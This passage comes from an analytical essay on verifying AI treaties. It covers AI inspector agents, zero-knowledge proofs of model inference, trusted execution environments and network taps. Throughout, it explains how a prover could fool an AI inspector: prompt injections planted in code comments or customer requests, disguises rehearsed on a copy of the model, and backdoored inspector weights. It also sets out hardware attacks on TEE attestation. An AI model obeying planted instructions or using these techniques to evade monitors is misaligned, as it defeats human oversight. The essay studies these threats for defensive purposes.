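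Suppose a company plants such a comment and the auditor wrongly answers "true". The verifier receives the answer and signed hashes, but can't recover the comment from them. The transcript stays in the company's private archive, and only the company can decrypt the auditor's report. The comment will be discovered only if someone becomes suspicious for another reason, perhaps because an employee talks, and can then force the company to open its archive. If the company then produced a clean replacement file, it would not match the committed hash, and if the file were missing, a judge could draw conclusions from that.

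Cankaya uses a standard condition for deterrence, which is that the chance of being caught, multiplied by the penalty, must be greater than the expected gain from cheating. If there is a 10% chance that anyone becomes suspicious and a 50% chance that they can then force the company to release the record, the chance of being caught is 5%, so the penalty must be more than 20 times the gain. A penalty that large is plausible for a company whose directors could go to prison. But a state can usually refuse to open its archives, and if there is no chance of forcing it to release the record, no penalty is large enough.

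An agreement could make checks of old records routine, so the verifier wouldn't need grounds for suspicion to request one. In Cankaya's design, the verifier holds hashes of the evidence and can later demand that the prover feed the matching records into an auditing room inside the prover's own facility. A prover that can't produce them fails the check. Cankaya points out that the parties can also examine old records with newer software, so a cheat would have to fool both today's inspector and models that don't exist yet. A private copy of today's inspector would be much less help against those later models. But if a newer model finds the deception two years later, the prover may already have trained and used its forbidden system.

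Rowstron suggests that the verifier could catch an injection during the audit by asking the model whether the files contain any evidence of one. But the same model would read the same planted text to answer, and a prover with a copy of the model could test the injection against that question too.

The auditor can also compare the files it opens with its earlier search results. If a file should have appeared in a search but did not, the prover has been hiding it. This works for planted instructions, because they have no effect unless the auditor opens the file. It works less well for a file that records forbidden training, which the prover hopes the auditor will never open. That file would still be on the committed list, but the prover can give it an unremarkable name, and a large project can contain thousands of files.

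Even a complete record may not prove intent to deceive. A comment ordering the auditor to ignore errors is hard to explain as an accident, but a wrong label on a dataset could be a clerical mistake. A prover that expects someone to read the record later can choose a deception that looks like carelessness.

### Appeals, and rehearsal outside the ledger

*Auditor-in-a-Box* (2026) describes another prototype, which runs an open-weight model in a real TEE. Its designers mainly had AI companies in mind, but they also mention treaties between states. The two parties first write a plan that lists the inputs, every step of the analysis, and the outputs. Each step is either a short program or a prompt for a named model. Both parties sign the plan, and neither can change it alone.

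In one example, a user uploads her chat messages and an AI company may ask only what percentage are about work. The system checks that the question is within the agreed limits, has the model sort the messages, and runs a program that looks for personal details and withholds groups smaller than three. The company receives only the totals. A related paper, *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, proposes this method for companies that want to check chats for misuse without being able to search them for anything else.

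For an inspection, the plan could limit the output to a single bit, a yes or no. One answer a week would release at most 52 bits a year, less than one of Rowstron's 40-question sessions. Agreeing on the prompt would take work, because a small change in wording can alter what the model flags. *Auditor-in-a-Box* compares this to drafting a contract and proposes tools that would show both parties how a prompt behaves on different data.

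The fixed plan protects the prover's secrets better, but it also makes deception easier because the prover knows exactly which questions to prepare for. The designers don't discuss this drawback. In Agentic Witnessing, the verifier chooses each question after the prover has committed to its files, so the prover has to prepare for many possible questions.

A party that the model flags can appeal in two ways. It can make a minimal change to the data that removes the flag, such as correcting a typing error. Or it can propose another question that reveals an innocent explanation, for instance that an apparent politician's name is really an internal product's name. The system evaluates the appeal inside the TEE under prompts that both parties have signed. The designers argue that a wrongly flagged party has evidence that would clear it, and a guilty one does not. If so, the parties could make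 the inspector more sensitive and rely on appeals to correct the extra false alarms.

The argument is persuasive for innocent parties if the model can understand their evidence, but much weaker for guilty ones, because a prover can manufacture evidence. Looking for the smallest change that removes a flag is also almost exactly how an attacker looks for an adversarial input. A prover could present that change as a corrected typo. If the prover had already committed to the files, the parties would at least need to keep the original with the correction, so that someone could later ask why such a small change mattered.

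*Auditor-in-a-Box* uses a public ledger to try to prevent abuse. The system can add entries, but nobody can delete them. The ledger records every rejected question and every appeal, successful or not. For a successful appeal, a model adds a few words of explanation, such as "Corrected a misspelled name." An honest party should leave only an occasional correction, while someone searching for a disguise that works would leave a long record of failures. If the inspector caught 90% of disguises, a prover practising on the real system would receive nine rejections, on average, before its first success.

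But the prover can rehearse on its own copy of the model instead, since the weights are public and the signed plan contains the prompts. The ledger would then show no failures, or a single successful appeal that looked like an honest correction. Greater sensitivity would make such an appeal even harder to notice, because it would be mixed in with honest appeals against false alarms, of which there would be 49 in the earlier example.

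The designers acknowledge this problem and assume that either party can probe an identical copy of the model as much as it likes. To make it harder to rehearse an attack, they suggest choosing at random between several models or letting each side add a secret filter. No one who wanted to break the prototype has tested it. The public demonstration isn't secure, since anyone can sign in as both parties and see each side's data.

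Neither the ledger nor the signed plan proves that the prover submitted everything. *Auditor-in-a-Box* distinguishes between showing that a declared process takes place and showing that nothing else does. To show that nothing else does, it proposes that a human evaluator with wide access return periodically to check that the audit is still connected to the company's real systems and to look for new questions to ask. This has some precedent among companies, since the evaluation group METR has placed a tester inside Anthropic. But a state that guards its AI code like a military secret would be unlikely to let in a rival's evaluator.

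Cankaya would instead put devices on the network cables to hash the data entering and leaving the machines. The prover then couldn't prepare a cleaner set of records for the inspector, but it could still send misleading text through the cables. Cankaya therefore lists resistance to prompt injection as an open problem for inspector agents, along with whether these agents will become more robust as the AI systems they monitor become more capable.

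## What can a zero-knowledge proof settle?

Agentic Witnessing and Auditor-in-a-Box keep the prover's files inside a machine that the verifier can't look into, so the verifier has to trust that machine to run the agreed inspector. A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for that trust. The prover would run the inspector on its own computer, then prove mathematically, without revealing the files, that the computer had followed the program exactly.

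Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain zero-knowledge proofs with marbles in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. Alice wants to convince Bob that her two small bags hold the same number of marbles, without revealing the number. For each of ten pairs of buckets, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in each bucket. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles in them. If the buckets in each of those pairs match, Alice empties one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair, and Bob checks that the two totals are equal.

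A zero-knowledge proof needs three properties:

- **Completeness:** if the claim is true and both sides follow the rules, the verifier accepts it. Bob always accepts equal bags.
- **Soundness:** if the claim is false, the verifier will probably reject it, whatever the prover tries. If Alice's bags hold 20 and 23 marbles, she can put three extra marbles in one bucket to make up the difference. But Bob has to leave that pair until last, and the chance of that is one in ten.
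- **Zero knowledge:** the verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true. Bob ends up with two equal, large numbers, which he could have made up himself.

### A warhead that leaves no picture

Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014), in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, applied zero-knowledge proofs to warheads. Their protocol never records the secret, whereas an information barrier records a secret measurement and then has to guard it.

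The host places the warhead between a neutron source and a set of detectors. Each detector contains tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, so it needs no electronics. Dense parts of the warhead stop more neutrons, and the bubble counts would normally form a picture of its insides. To prevent this, the host exposes the detectors beforehand, in private, to give each one exactly the bubbles that a genuine warhead will block. Suppose that a detector with nothing in front of it would collect 1,000 bubbles:

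| Position of the detector | Bubbles added beforehand | Bubbles through a genuine warhead | Total | Bubbles through a fake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind dense metal | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 450 | 1,150 |
| Behind a hollow part | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Beside the warhead | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A genuine warhead produces the same total in every detector, as if nothing had been in front of them. The random variation in these totals reveals nothing about the warhead either. Bubble counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean, and the sum of two independent Poisson counts is also Poisson. Every total therefore has a standard deviation of about √1,000, or 32, whether most of its bubbles came from the preparation or from the measurement.

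A dishonest host could prepare detectors to match a fake warhead, so the host must supply two supposedly identical sets. The inspector chooses at random which set to use on the inspected object and which on a reference warhead. If one set matches the fake and the other matches the reference, there is a 50% chance that the inspector will use each set on the wrong object, making both results uneven. After five rounds with fresh detectors, the host has a 1 in 32 chance of escaping detection.

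Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) extended the calculation to larger groups in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*. Suppose a host presents one reference warhead and nine fakes, with one set of detectors that matches the reference and nine that match the fakes. Every item is paired with a matching set only if the reference gets its own, which has a probability of 1/10. If the test misses a wrong pairing 10% of the time, the host's chance of escaping detection in one round is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%.

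Philippe and colleagues ran the first experiment, using steel and aluminium cubes under a hood in place of a warhead. With about 1,200 bubbles per detector, the matching object gave a flat result. The test clearly detected a reversed arrangement, an extra steel cube and a missing one. Replacing one steel cube with aluminium was harder to detect, since chance alone would produce a deviation that large about 1.3% of the time. For such small changes, they recommended a stricter test or more repetitions.

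### Someone has to vouch for the first one

A panel at Sandia National Laboratories reviewed the protocol in 2014. In *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015), the panel pointed out that the test shows only that the objects the host presents are alike. They could all match each other and also match an empty container. The inspector needs one warhead known from other evidence to be genuine, and has to keep track of it from then on. The panel suggested choosing several warheads at random from a large deployed force and testing whether they match. To cheat, the host would need to have already put fakes on many of its working missiles.

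The panel also found that a failed test could reveal secrets. If the warhead is slightly out of position, its edges show up in the bubble counts. If the neutron source fails to switch on, the detectors contain only the bubbles added beforehand, which form a complete negative of the warhead. For the same reason, an inspector can't safely check the equipment by testing a known fake.

*A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015) proposed a remedy for accidents. After the measurement, someone photographs the detectors but leaves the film undeveloped, as a physical commitment to their state. The host then examines the detectors in private and releases them only if they contain no secrets. If the host releases them, the inspector can develop the film to check that the host didn't alter them.

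Later experiments improved the measurements. *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement* (Sweany, Marleau and colleagues, 2025) reports twenty laboratory trials of a system that detects a warhead's own neutrons, and concludes that it raised the alarm often enough to encourage compliance. Other researchers have used neutrons of particular energies to catch a host that swaps one isotope for another. The analog information barrier in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach, though it still needs a reference warhead. Only 15 of its roughly 500 large components ever carry the sensitive signal, and a uranium foil of secret thickness disguises the counts.

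In *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm*, Lyu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) at the China Institute of Atomic Energy tried to verify warheads without a zero-knowledge proof. They trained a neural network on simulated neutron measurements of genuine and fake warheads. A plastic wall with a secret pattern of holes scrambles the neutrons before they reach the detectors, and the network classifies the object by whether it contains enough highly enriched uranium for a chain reaction. It also classifies loose pieces of uranium with the right mass and enrichment as genuine. Lyu and colleagues present this as evidence that the network doesn't reveal a warhead's design, but it also means that a host could keep a warhead and submit a box of uranium instead.

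The Chinese protocol also requires the inspector to trust a trained classifier, whereas the original compares two objects directly. The host helps build the classifier and would therefore know it well. Lyu and colleagues tested it on fakes with missing or less enriched uranium, but report no attempt to design an object to fool it.

*Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* (Turturica and Iancu, 2023) takes this danger into account. In its proposal, an independent authority owns the network and runs it on encrypted measurements, while the host and inspector get only a limited number of trial runs to look for its weaknesses. The network was right in 30 of 32 simulated comparisons (93.8%). Two rival states would first have to find an authority they both trusted with the network.

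### A valid proof of a wrong verdict

For machine learning, a zero-knowledge proof establishes a statement of the form

C(w, x) = y

C is a program that both sides know, w is hidden data the prover has committed to, x is public input, and y is the result. In an inspection, C could be the AI inspector, w a day's records from the data centre, x the rule that applies, and y the verdict "compliant".

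A verifier can use random checks to test a calculation without repeating it. Suppose someone claims that multiplying two large tables of numbers, A and B, gives a third, C′. The verifier picks a random column of numbers r, multiplies B by r and then A by the result, and compares this with C′ multiplied by r. For tables with 5,000 rows and columns, this takes 75 million multiplications instead of 125 billion. If the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime number p, a wrong C′ passes with a probability of at most 1/p. Proof systems for neural networks use more elaborate random checks and apply them to commitments, so the verifier doesn't need to see the tables.

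In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) describes such a system for language models and calculates a soundness error of 2⁻¹⁰³, or about one in 10³¹, so a false proof is very unlikely to be accepted by chance. But this number measures how reliably the proof checks the calculation, not how well C detects violations.

In the earlier example, a prover got a day of forbidden training past a simple inspector by slightly lowering every power reading. Suppose the prover now commits to the lowered readings and proves that they score below the inspector's limit. The proof is valid because the lowered readings do score below the limit. If C is instead a language model and w contains a code comment that tricks the model into answering "compliant", the prover can also produce a valid proof that the model gave that answer.

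A prover can likewise generate a valid proof for any disguised input that got past its own copy of the inspector. The proof would rule out a hidden switch in the computer that ran the inspector, which is an improvement over the nuclear information barriers, but it would not reveal a mistake or a backdoor in the inspector's weights.

The proof also can't show where w came from. Instead of disguising a violation, the prover could commit to readings from a day when it complied, or leave the incriminating file out of the committed records. Similarly, Glaser and Goldston's protocol tests whether a declared warhead is genuine, and they treated the search for undeclared warheads as a separate problem. To connect the committed data with what happened in the data centre, the verifier needs trustworthy equipment that records the data at the source.

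### Which model gave this answer?

Proofs are much more useful when the rule is exact. Suppose an agreement allows a data centre to run only models on an approved list, and the parties hold a commitment to each approved model's weights. The verifier picks one of the data centre's answers. The prover then proves that a model with the committed weights turns the recorded prompt into exactly that answer. Here w is the weights, x is the prompt, y is the answer, and C is the ordinary procedure for running the model. The verifier doesn't have to rely on anyone's judgement of what the text means.

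Companies have a commercial reason to want such proofs. Qu, Sun and colleagues developed *zkGPT* because a provider could secretly use a smaller model than the customer paid for. Sable's proof covers the whole reply, including where it stops and the random choices among possible next words. Those choices must follow from a seed the provider didn't pick, so it can't try different ones until it gets the reply it wants.

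A proof could also show that a model with committed weights scored below an agreed limit on a test for dangerous abilities, but not that the test measures the danger. Baker and colleagues caution that confirming a state has met a technical rule doesn't establish that the rule achieves its purpose. An approved model can still help with fraud, and proving which model answered wouldn't prevent that.

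### From 803 seconds to nine

In 2024 a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. The best systems are now much faster.

| System | Parameters in the model | Tokens | Time to prove | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | 2,048 | 803 seconds | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | 4,096 | 92.5 seconds | No |
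| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | 16,384 | 398 seconds | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 1,024 | About 9 seconds, in batches of 24 | Yes |

FlashProve comes from Anthropic, and the figures for it here are Solberg's. Each system ran on a single chip. Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token, partly because it ran on a newer chip. FlashProve is about as fast as Sable by this measure if one counts only the parameters in use, but by default it proves only the next token after a passage, not a whole reply.

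Progress has been uneven. zkGPT, published in 2025, took about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor to generate a proof for GPT-2, a small model from 2019. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that a different system took 104 seconds for the smallest version of GPT-2 and 526 seconds for a larger one, with only 16 tokens of text.

Even Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an answer as to produce it. As recently as April 2026, Liu's *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* put the usual overhead at 1,000 to 10,000 times. Proving everything a data centre does would still take too much computing, but proving one randomly chosen request in 1,000 would add only about 5%. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept verification hardware that costs less than 10% of what it monitors, and preferably less than 1%.

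Proving an AI inspector's verdict is now practical too. A 32-billion-parameter inspector could read a million tokens of code in 61 pieces, and at Sable's speed, one chip could prove all of that work in under seven hours. Secrecy is harder to achieve. Sable isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model's weights. FlashProve hides the weights, but an inspection would need to hide the files that the model reads.

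Training takes much longer to prove. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports 130.6 seconds to prove the covered work for a 512-token piece of training on a 13-billion-parameter model. If the developer trained that model on 2 trillion tokens, one machine working at that rate would need about 16,000 years to prove every piece. The prover can realistically prove only a sample, and the verifier has to choose it after the prover has committed to its records.

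### Rounding errors

A zero-knowledge proof requires a calculation with one exact answer, but ordinary AI chips can give different answers to the same calculation. They round after each step, so the result depends on the order of the steps. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then adds the other 4 and rounds to 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Chips add thousands of numbers at a time, in an order that can depend on the hardware, the software and how many other requests they are handling. The differences are usually tiny, but one can change which word the model chooses, and then every later word may change.

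Solberg avoids this by converting the model to whole-number arithmetic with fixed rounding rules. On one set of texts, the converted model's first choice for the next token matched the original's 86.3% of the time, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 8.3% higher. Two other converted models scored within 1.7 percentage points of their originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. An operator would have to serve the converted model to its customers, because a proof about that model doesn't cover answers from the original.

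Sable works with remainders after division by a prime slightly above 2.1 billion, so it treats two whole numbers that differ by that prime as equal. A cheater could therefore swap one intermediate result for another and still satisfy every equation. To prevent this, Solberg had to prove limits on the size of each intermediate number.

### Running the calculation again

For now, Cankaya prefers to repeat some of the work, with zero-knowledge proofs as the alternative if they become practical enough. The verifier picks some of the committed records at random, and computers in the auditing room at the prover's site run the same model on the same input. A fast but untrusted chip can do the heavy calculation, provided it doesn't receive the prover's claimed answer, which a compromised chip could copy without doing the work. A smaller trusted computer then compares the two answers.

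Repeating a calculation takes about as much computing as doing it the first time, and much less than proving it. But both sides have to trust the arrangements in the room, because the secret data is there in readable form. Rounding errors also remain a problem, although Cankaya cites a system, Verde, that gets identical results on several kinds of NVIDIA chip by fixing the order of operations. If the results differ, the prover may have lied about the job, or the equipment may have malfunctioned. If they agree, the verifier knows that the calculation was done correctly, but re-running an inspector that the prover has fooled will produce the same wrong verdict.

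Some methods check even less. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a system that commits to all the intermediate values of a calculation in 5.8 milliseconds and reveals only those along a path through the network. zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a proof for the same 7-billion-parameter model. The faster method gives weaker assurance because the verifier doesn't see what happened outside the revealed path.

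Liu's method commits to a summary of a model's internal activity for each reply, adding at most 2.1% to the running time. It detected all 17 substitute models that Liu tried. But a provider can pass by running the approved model alongside the substitute and committing to the approved model's activity. Running both would eliminate the savings for a company that substitutes a cheaper model, but a state that wants to use a forbidden model might be willing to pay for both.

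Early "proof-of-learning" schemes show the risk of relying on checks that have no proof of soundness. A developer saved copies of a model at intervals during training, and a verifier re-ran some of the stretches between them. Because of rounding errors, the verifier had to accept results that only approximately matched the saved copies. Other researchers exploited that tolerance to forge training histories that passed the check, using much less computation than real training. Baker and colleagues still list detecting code and data designed to fool partial re-runs as an open problem.

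## Can sealed hardware protect the inspection?

Even the fastest zero-knowledge proofs take tens of times more computing than the work they check. A trusted execution environment (TEE), the sealed part of a processor that Agentic Witnessing relies on, takes much less because it runs the inspector only once, at nearly normal speed. It also signs a statement of what it ran. But the verifier has to trust the processor, its manufacturer and, with today's products, whoever can open the server.

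### How a chip vouches for a program

Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain the TEE that AMD builds into its server processors. It protects a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can share a physical server with others. The program that manages the virtual machines, called the hypervisor, can normally read everything inside them, but AMD's design assumes that the hypervisor is hostile. A sealed inspector at the data centre would work like this:

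1. The prover's server starts a virtual machine containing the inspector. A small security processor on the same chip creates a random encryption key, and the chip encrypts everything the inspector stores in the server's memory. The prover's own software never gets the key.
2. The security processor computes a hash of the program before it starts. This hash is called the measurement. If the program loads anything later, such as the model's weights, it has to check that itself.
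3. The security processor puts the measurement in a report and signs it. The signing key comes from fuses that AMD set when it made the chip.
4. The verifier uses AMD's certificates to check that a genuine AMD chip signed the report, then compares the measurement with the hash of the inspector that both states approved.

TRIS, the American warhead-checking device, could also compute a hash of its software, but no outside party vouched for the hardware that computed the hash. A TEE's manufacturer vouches for the TEE's hardware.

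A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to protect the inspector's program from tampering and keep the prover's files hidden from the verifier. Like a zero-knowledge proof, it doesn't guarantee that the input is true or that the verdict is right. Asad and colleagues point out that attestation identifies the code but doesn't show that it is sound, so a chip will also sign an attestation for a program that contains a backdoor. The prover also controls the power supply, so it can switch the machine off when an inspection would be inconvenient and blame a fault.

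The signature is only as trustworthy as the manufacturer's security. Asad and colleagues list what a user of AMD's system has to assume, including that AMD put no backdoor in the chip, has kept its root keys secret, and wrote firmware without exploitable flaws. They describe this as exchanging trust in many parties for "concentrated trust in one". A user also has to assume that the company housing the server will not physically attack it. A bank renting a cloud server may accept that, but in an inspection the server would be in the prover's building.

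### Attacks in 2025 and 2026

According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, TEEs are vulnerable to physical attacks because designers gave up some resistance to people who can touch the machine in order to make TEEs fast enough for cloud computing. Researchers have since shown how little such an attack costs.

In 2025 a $50 device called Battering RAM defeated the protection on some Intel and AMD servers (SecurityWeek, *Battering RAM Attack Breaks Intel and AMD Security Tech With $50 Device*). Another attack that year, TEE.fail, worked on servers with newer memory. SecurityWeek reports that it could extract the keys that sign attestation reports, and that an attacker could use these keys to bypass NVIDIA's protection for AI chips too. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a device from $159 worth of parts that takes minutes to install. It affects Intel and AMD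 servers, and on Intel's TDX system it let a program of the attacker's choice pass attestation as a trusted one. They list government-compelled access among the ways an attacker might reach a server, and a government that is itself the prover would already have that access.

Other attacks need no tampering with the hardware, only control of the server's software and firmware, which a prover would also have. *Mior* (2026), by researchers at ETH Zurich, describes an attack on AMD's system that can read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the attack gave access to a protected machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts, though the team tested only one chip. It also covers Skyfall, which recovered a disk-encryption key from a protected test machine. *Insecure Despite Proven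 Updated* (2026) describes how to extract the secret from which AMD's first generation of these chips derives its signing keys.

Intel and AMD do not promise that their products will stop physical attacks. After TEE.fail, AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix, and Intel kept its existing position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD has sometimes done more than its policy requires. In December 2025 it released updates against a different physical attack, although AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes that attack as out of scope too. AMD also treated Mior and Skyfall as flaws to repair, and planned to send server makers the last updates for its server chips in November and December 2026.

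Software updates cannot fully repair the weakness behind the Battering RAM and TEE.fail attacks. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) traces both to how current processors encrypt memory, which only a redesigned chip can change. Until such chips are available, Sakurai proposes that an organisation sign a certificate for each chip it guards, so a customer can check that the machine is in a secure building. Intel has a similar scheme. Either would help the bank, but in an inspection the certificate would confirm that the machine is held by the party most likely to attack it.

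Ordinary attestation does not establish which machine is answering. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation report to a network connection, and none stopped an attacker from diverting the connection to a compromised machine.

The danger depends on where the sealed computer is. If it is at the prover's site, the prover could forge a report and run an inspector that always answers "compliant". Most of the data in the computer's memory is the prover's own, but reading it would also reveal any questions or filters that the verifier meant to keep secret. If the computer is in the verifier's country, the verifier could open it and read the prover's files.

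### Distrust without a known flaw

Even if AMD and Intel repaired every weakness, a rival state would still have to trust the manufacturer. Sakurai notes that the manufacturer knows the signing key or the secret it is derived from. A manufacturer acting on its government's orders could therefore sign a report for a program that never ran. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are American companies, so Chinese officials would have to believe that the US government would never give such an order. American officials would have the same problem with a Chinese chip.

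Inspecting the chip would not prove that it is free of backdoors. Cankaya cites researchers who hid a backdoor by changing only the trace chemicals that give parts of a chip their electrical properties. They added no circuits and left the layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal it. Nuclear researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that two rivals could both trust, but Cankaya says they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips could withstand a determined state, and call a data centre that both sides trust "a tall order".

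### Recording first, judging later

Cankaya's working paper proposes a system in which each state trusts only its own computers. The few parts that both must inspect are mainly glass fibres, one-way optical links and the enclosures around the equipment, and none of them contains digital logic.

Devices called network taps record the traffic between a group of AI servers, perhaps a few hundred chips, and everything outside it. Each tap sits on the connecting cable, hashes the data in both directions, and sends the hashes to the verifier, while the data itself stays with the prover. A tap has no software to attack and doesn't interpret what it records.

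The verifier relies on the taps, so the prover will suspect them of leaking secrets. An optical splitter, which can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, gives the prover a copy of everything a tap sends. The prover computes the expected hashes from its own data and checks that the tap sent only those. The taps don't send timestamps, because their last digits could carry a hidden message. The prover's equipment also converts the signal to electricity and back to light before it leaves, which removes any message hidden in the light itself. A second splitter lets the verifier's device check that the hashes came through unchanged.

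The judging takes place in a guarded room at the prover's site, whose only network connections are a few monitored links. The room contains at least three computers built from independently sourced parts. The prover trusts one, the verifier another, and a third party the third. All receive the same input, and a result leaves the room only if they agree. A prover who has corrupted its own computer can block a finding of "violation", but can't make the verifier's computer report "compliant". A verifier who has corrupted its own computer can't use it to send out a stolen secret, because the others would not produce the same output.

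### One request, from Tuesday to Friday

At the data centre that may run models but not train them, a customer asks a model on Tuesday morning to summarise a contract. The request then passes through Cankaya's system as follows:

1. The tap hashes the request and the reply along with everything else on the cable, including file transfers and other customers' messages. It cannot tell where the request begins or ends.
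2. Both states store the hashes. The prover keeps the data and labels that stretch of it as a reply to a customer.
3. On Friday the verifier picks some hashes at random, and they happen to cover this request. Its challenge enters the room over a one-way link.
4. The prover supplies the stored data and the details needed to repeat the work, such as the model, the type of chip, and how many requests the chip was handling at once.
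5. Each of the three computers checks the data against Tuesday's hashes, reassembles the request and reply, and compares them with the prover's label.
6. Each computer has the declared model answer the request again, and checks that the reply is identical.
7. Software in the room, which could include an AI inspector, judges whether the work was inference, whether the model was on the approved list, and whether its use was allowed.
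8. The three computers compare verdicts. If they match, the result goes to both states.

A prover that can't produce matching data fails the check. If the model gives a different reply, the two states have to investigate. If the computers disagree, no result leaves the room, and the states investigate that too. A corrupted computer could still leak a single bit by causing a disagreement deliberately, so the states would need to agree on how many unexplained faults to tolerate.

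The verifier doesn't have to check much. If a share p of the traffic breaks the rules and the verifier checks n random samples, the chance of drawing at least one violation is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of the traffic violates the agreement, 300 random samples have a 95% chance of including at least one violation, almost regardless of the data centre's size.

Cankaya concedes that a prover could practise on a replica of the entire system, as it could with a copy of the inspector. But each time the prover attacked the equipment, it would have to defeat several independent defences at once. It would also have to make the verifier's devices produce plausible false hashes, because missing hashes would reveal the attack.

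### What nobody has demonstrated

The paper is a draft for engineers to check for mistakes, and no one has built the whole system. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya's earlier report on a workshop of about 40 people, says that the participants had mostly agreed on a first version to build and that technical demonstrations were at a very early stage.

Cankaya does not yet know how to install taps securely in a rival's data centre, or how to safely power them and the computers in the room. Engineers are still testing whether simple splitters work at the speeds of the fastest links inside data centres. The proposed system also needs a filter that removes hidden messages from ordinary network traffic. The most advanced one Cankaya found runs on a reprogrammable switch, which another state might tamper with, and nobody has made a version with fixed circuits.

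The prover might also send data past the taps by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks holding such leaks below a few thousand bits a second is much more achievable than stopping them completely. At 1,000 bits a second, smuggling out the weights of a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B would take about 200 years. But the same channel could carry about 20 words of plain text a second, enough for someone to use a forbidden model in secret. Inside the room, where the verifier's computer handles the prover's files, leaking even a few bits could matter.

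Disagreements between machines are a political problem as well as a technical one. A mismatch alone doesn't show whether someone cheated or a cosmic ray flipped a bit in memory. If the prover can blame malfunctions, it has less to fear from being caught, but the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every fault as cheating. Cankaya wants the parties to measure the usual faults in advance and agree on a procedure for investigating them, but doesn't specify the details of that procedure.

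The cost is uncertain too. Cankaya's estimate for the taps assumes that total traffic at the entrance is no more than about 100 times the traffic from customers' requests and replies, but the actual traffic through those cables is still unknown.

### Authentic evidence and honest evidence

Evidence is authentic if it is an unaltered record of what happened. It is honest only if it also gives the inspector a true impression of what the prover was doing. Network taps could do a lot to make evidence authentic, but they can't make it honest.

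With taps in place, a prover can't invent a log or hand over another day's records, because it has to produce data that crossed the cable at the stated time. It also can't attribute one model's replies to another, because the room repeats the computation. These are large improvements over the documents and logs an inspector would otherwise have to accept.

The prover still decides what to send through the cable. For example, it could split reinforcement learning between two sites, with the approved model attempting problems at the inspected site and hidden chips elsewhere updating the weights. The tap would record the real requests and replies, and the three computers would reproduce them exactly. Only the inspector could notice that the requests were training exercises rather than customers' questions, and the prover could have another model reword the exercises to look like ordinary questions.

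The prover could also have an employee pose as a customer and send a request containing text designed to mislead the inspector. If all three computers ran the same inspector, the text would probably lead them all to the same wrong verdict. Building the computers from different parts protects against a corrupted chip, but not against a flaw in a model they share. Running a different model on each would make the deception harder, but the models would disagree more often about honest borderline cases, and each disagreement would delay the result.

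Shaping real traffic is harder for the prover than inventing records, because every decoy uses chip time and disguised exercises still have to teach the model something. But the prover can rehearse this deception with unusual precision, because the system works only if a computation gives the same reply each time. The prover can run the approved model in private, show the exchange to its own copy of the inspector, and send through the cable only what passes.

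Random sampling offers little protection against such rehearsal. The 95% chance from 300 samples assumes that the inspector recognises every violation it sees. If it recognises only a share d of them, the chance that it catches at least one is

1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ

If violations still make up 1% of the traffic but the inspector sees through their disguises only 1% of the time, the chance of catching at least one falls from 95% to about 3%. The verifier would need nearly 30,000 samples to bring it back to 95%, and more if the prover found better disguises.

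## Can rivals share one inspector?

Both states have to accept whatever model Cankaya's three computers run, and each way of supplying it gives one state a reason to refuse. If both can examine the inspector, the prover can copy it and practice attacks on the copy. If the verifier keeps it secret, the prover can't tell whether the inspector is biased or whether its verdicts leak secrets. If one state built it, the other has to worry about a backdoor, a hidden weakness that lets whoever holds a secret key change the verdict.

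A backdoor does the most harm when the same model inspects both states. The state that built the model could use the backdoor's key to get any violation at its own site past the inspector, while its rival faced a working one. Rehearsing attacks against the model is less one-sided, because both states can do it.

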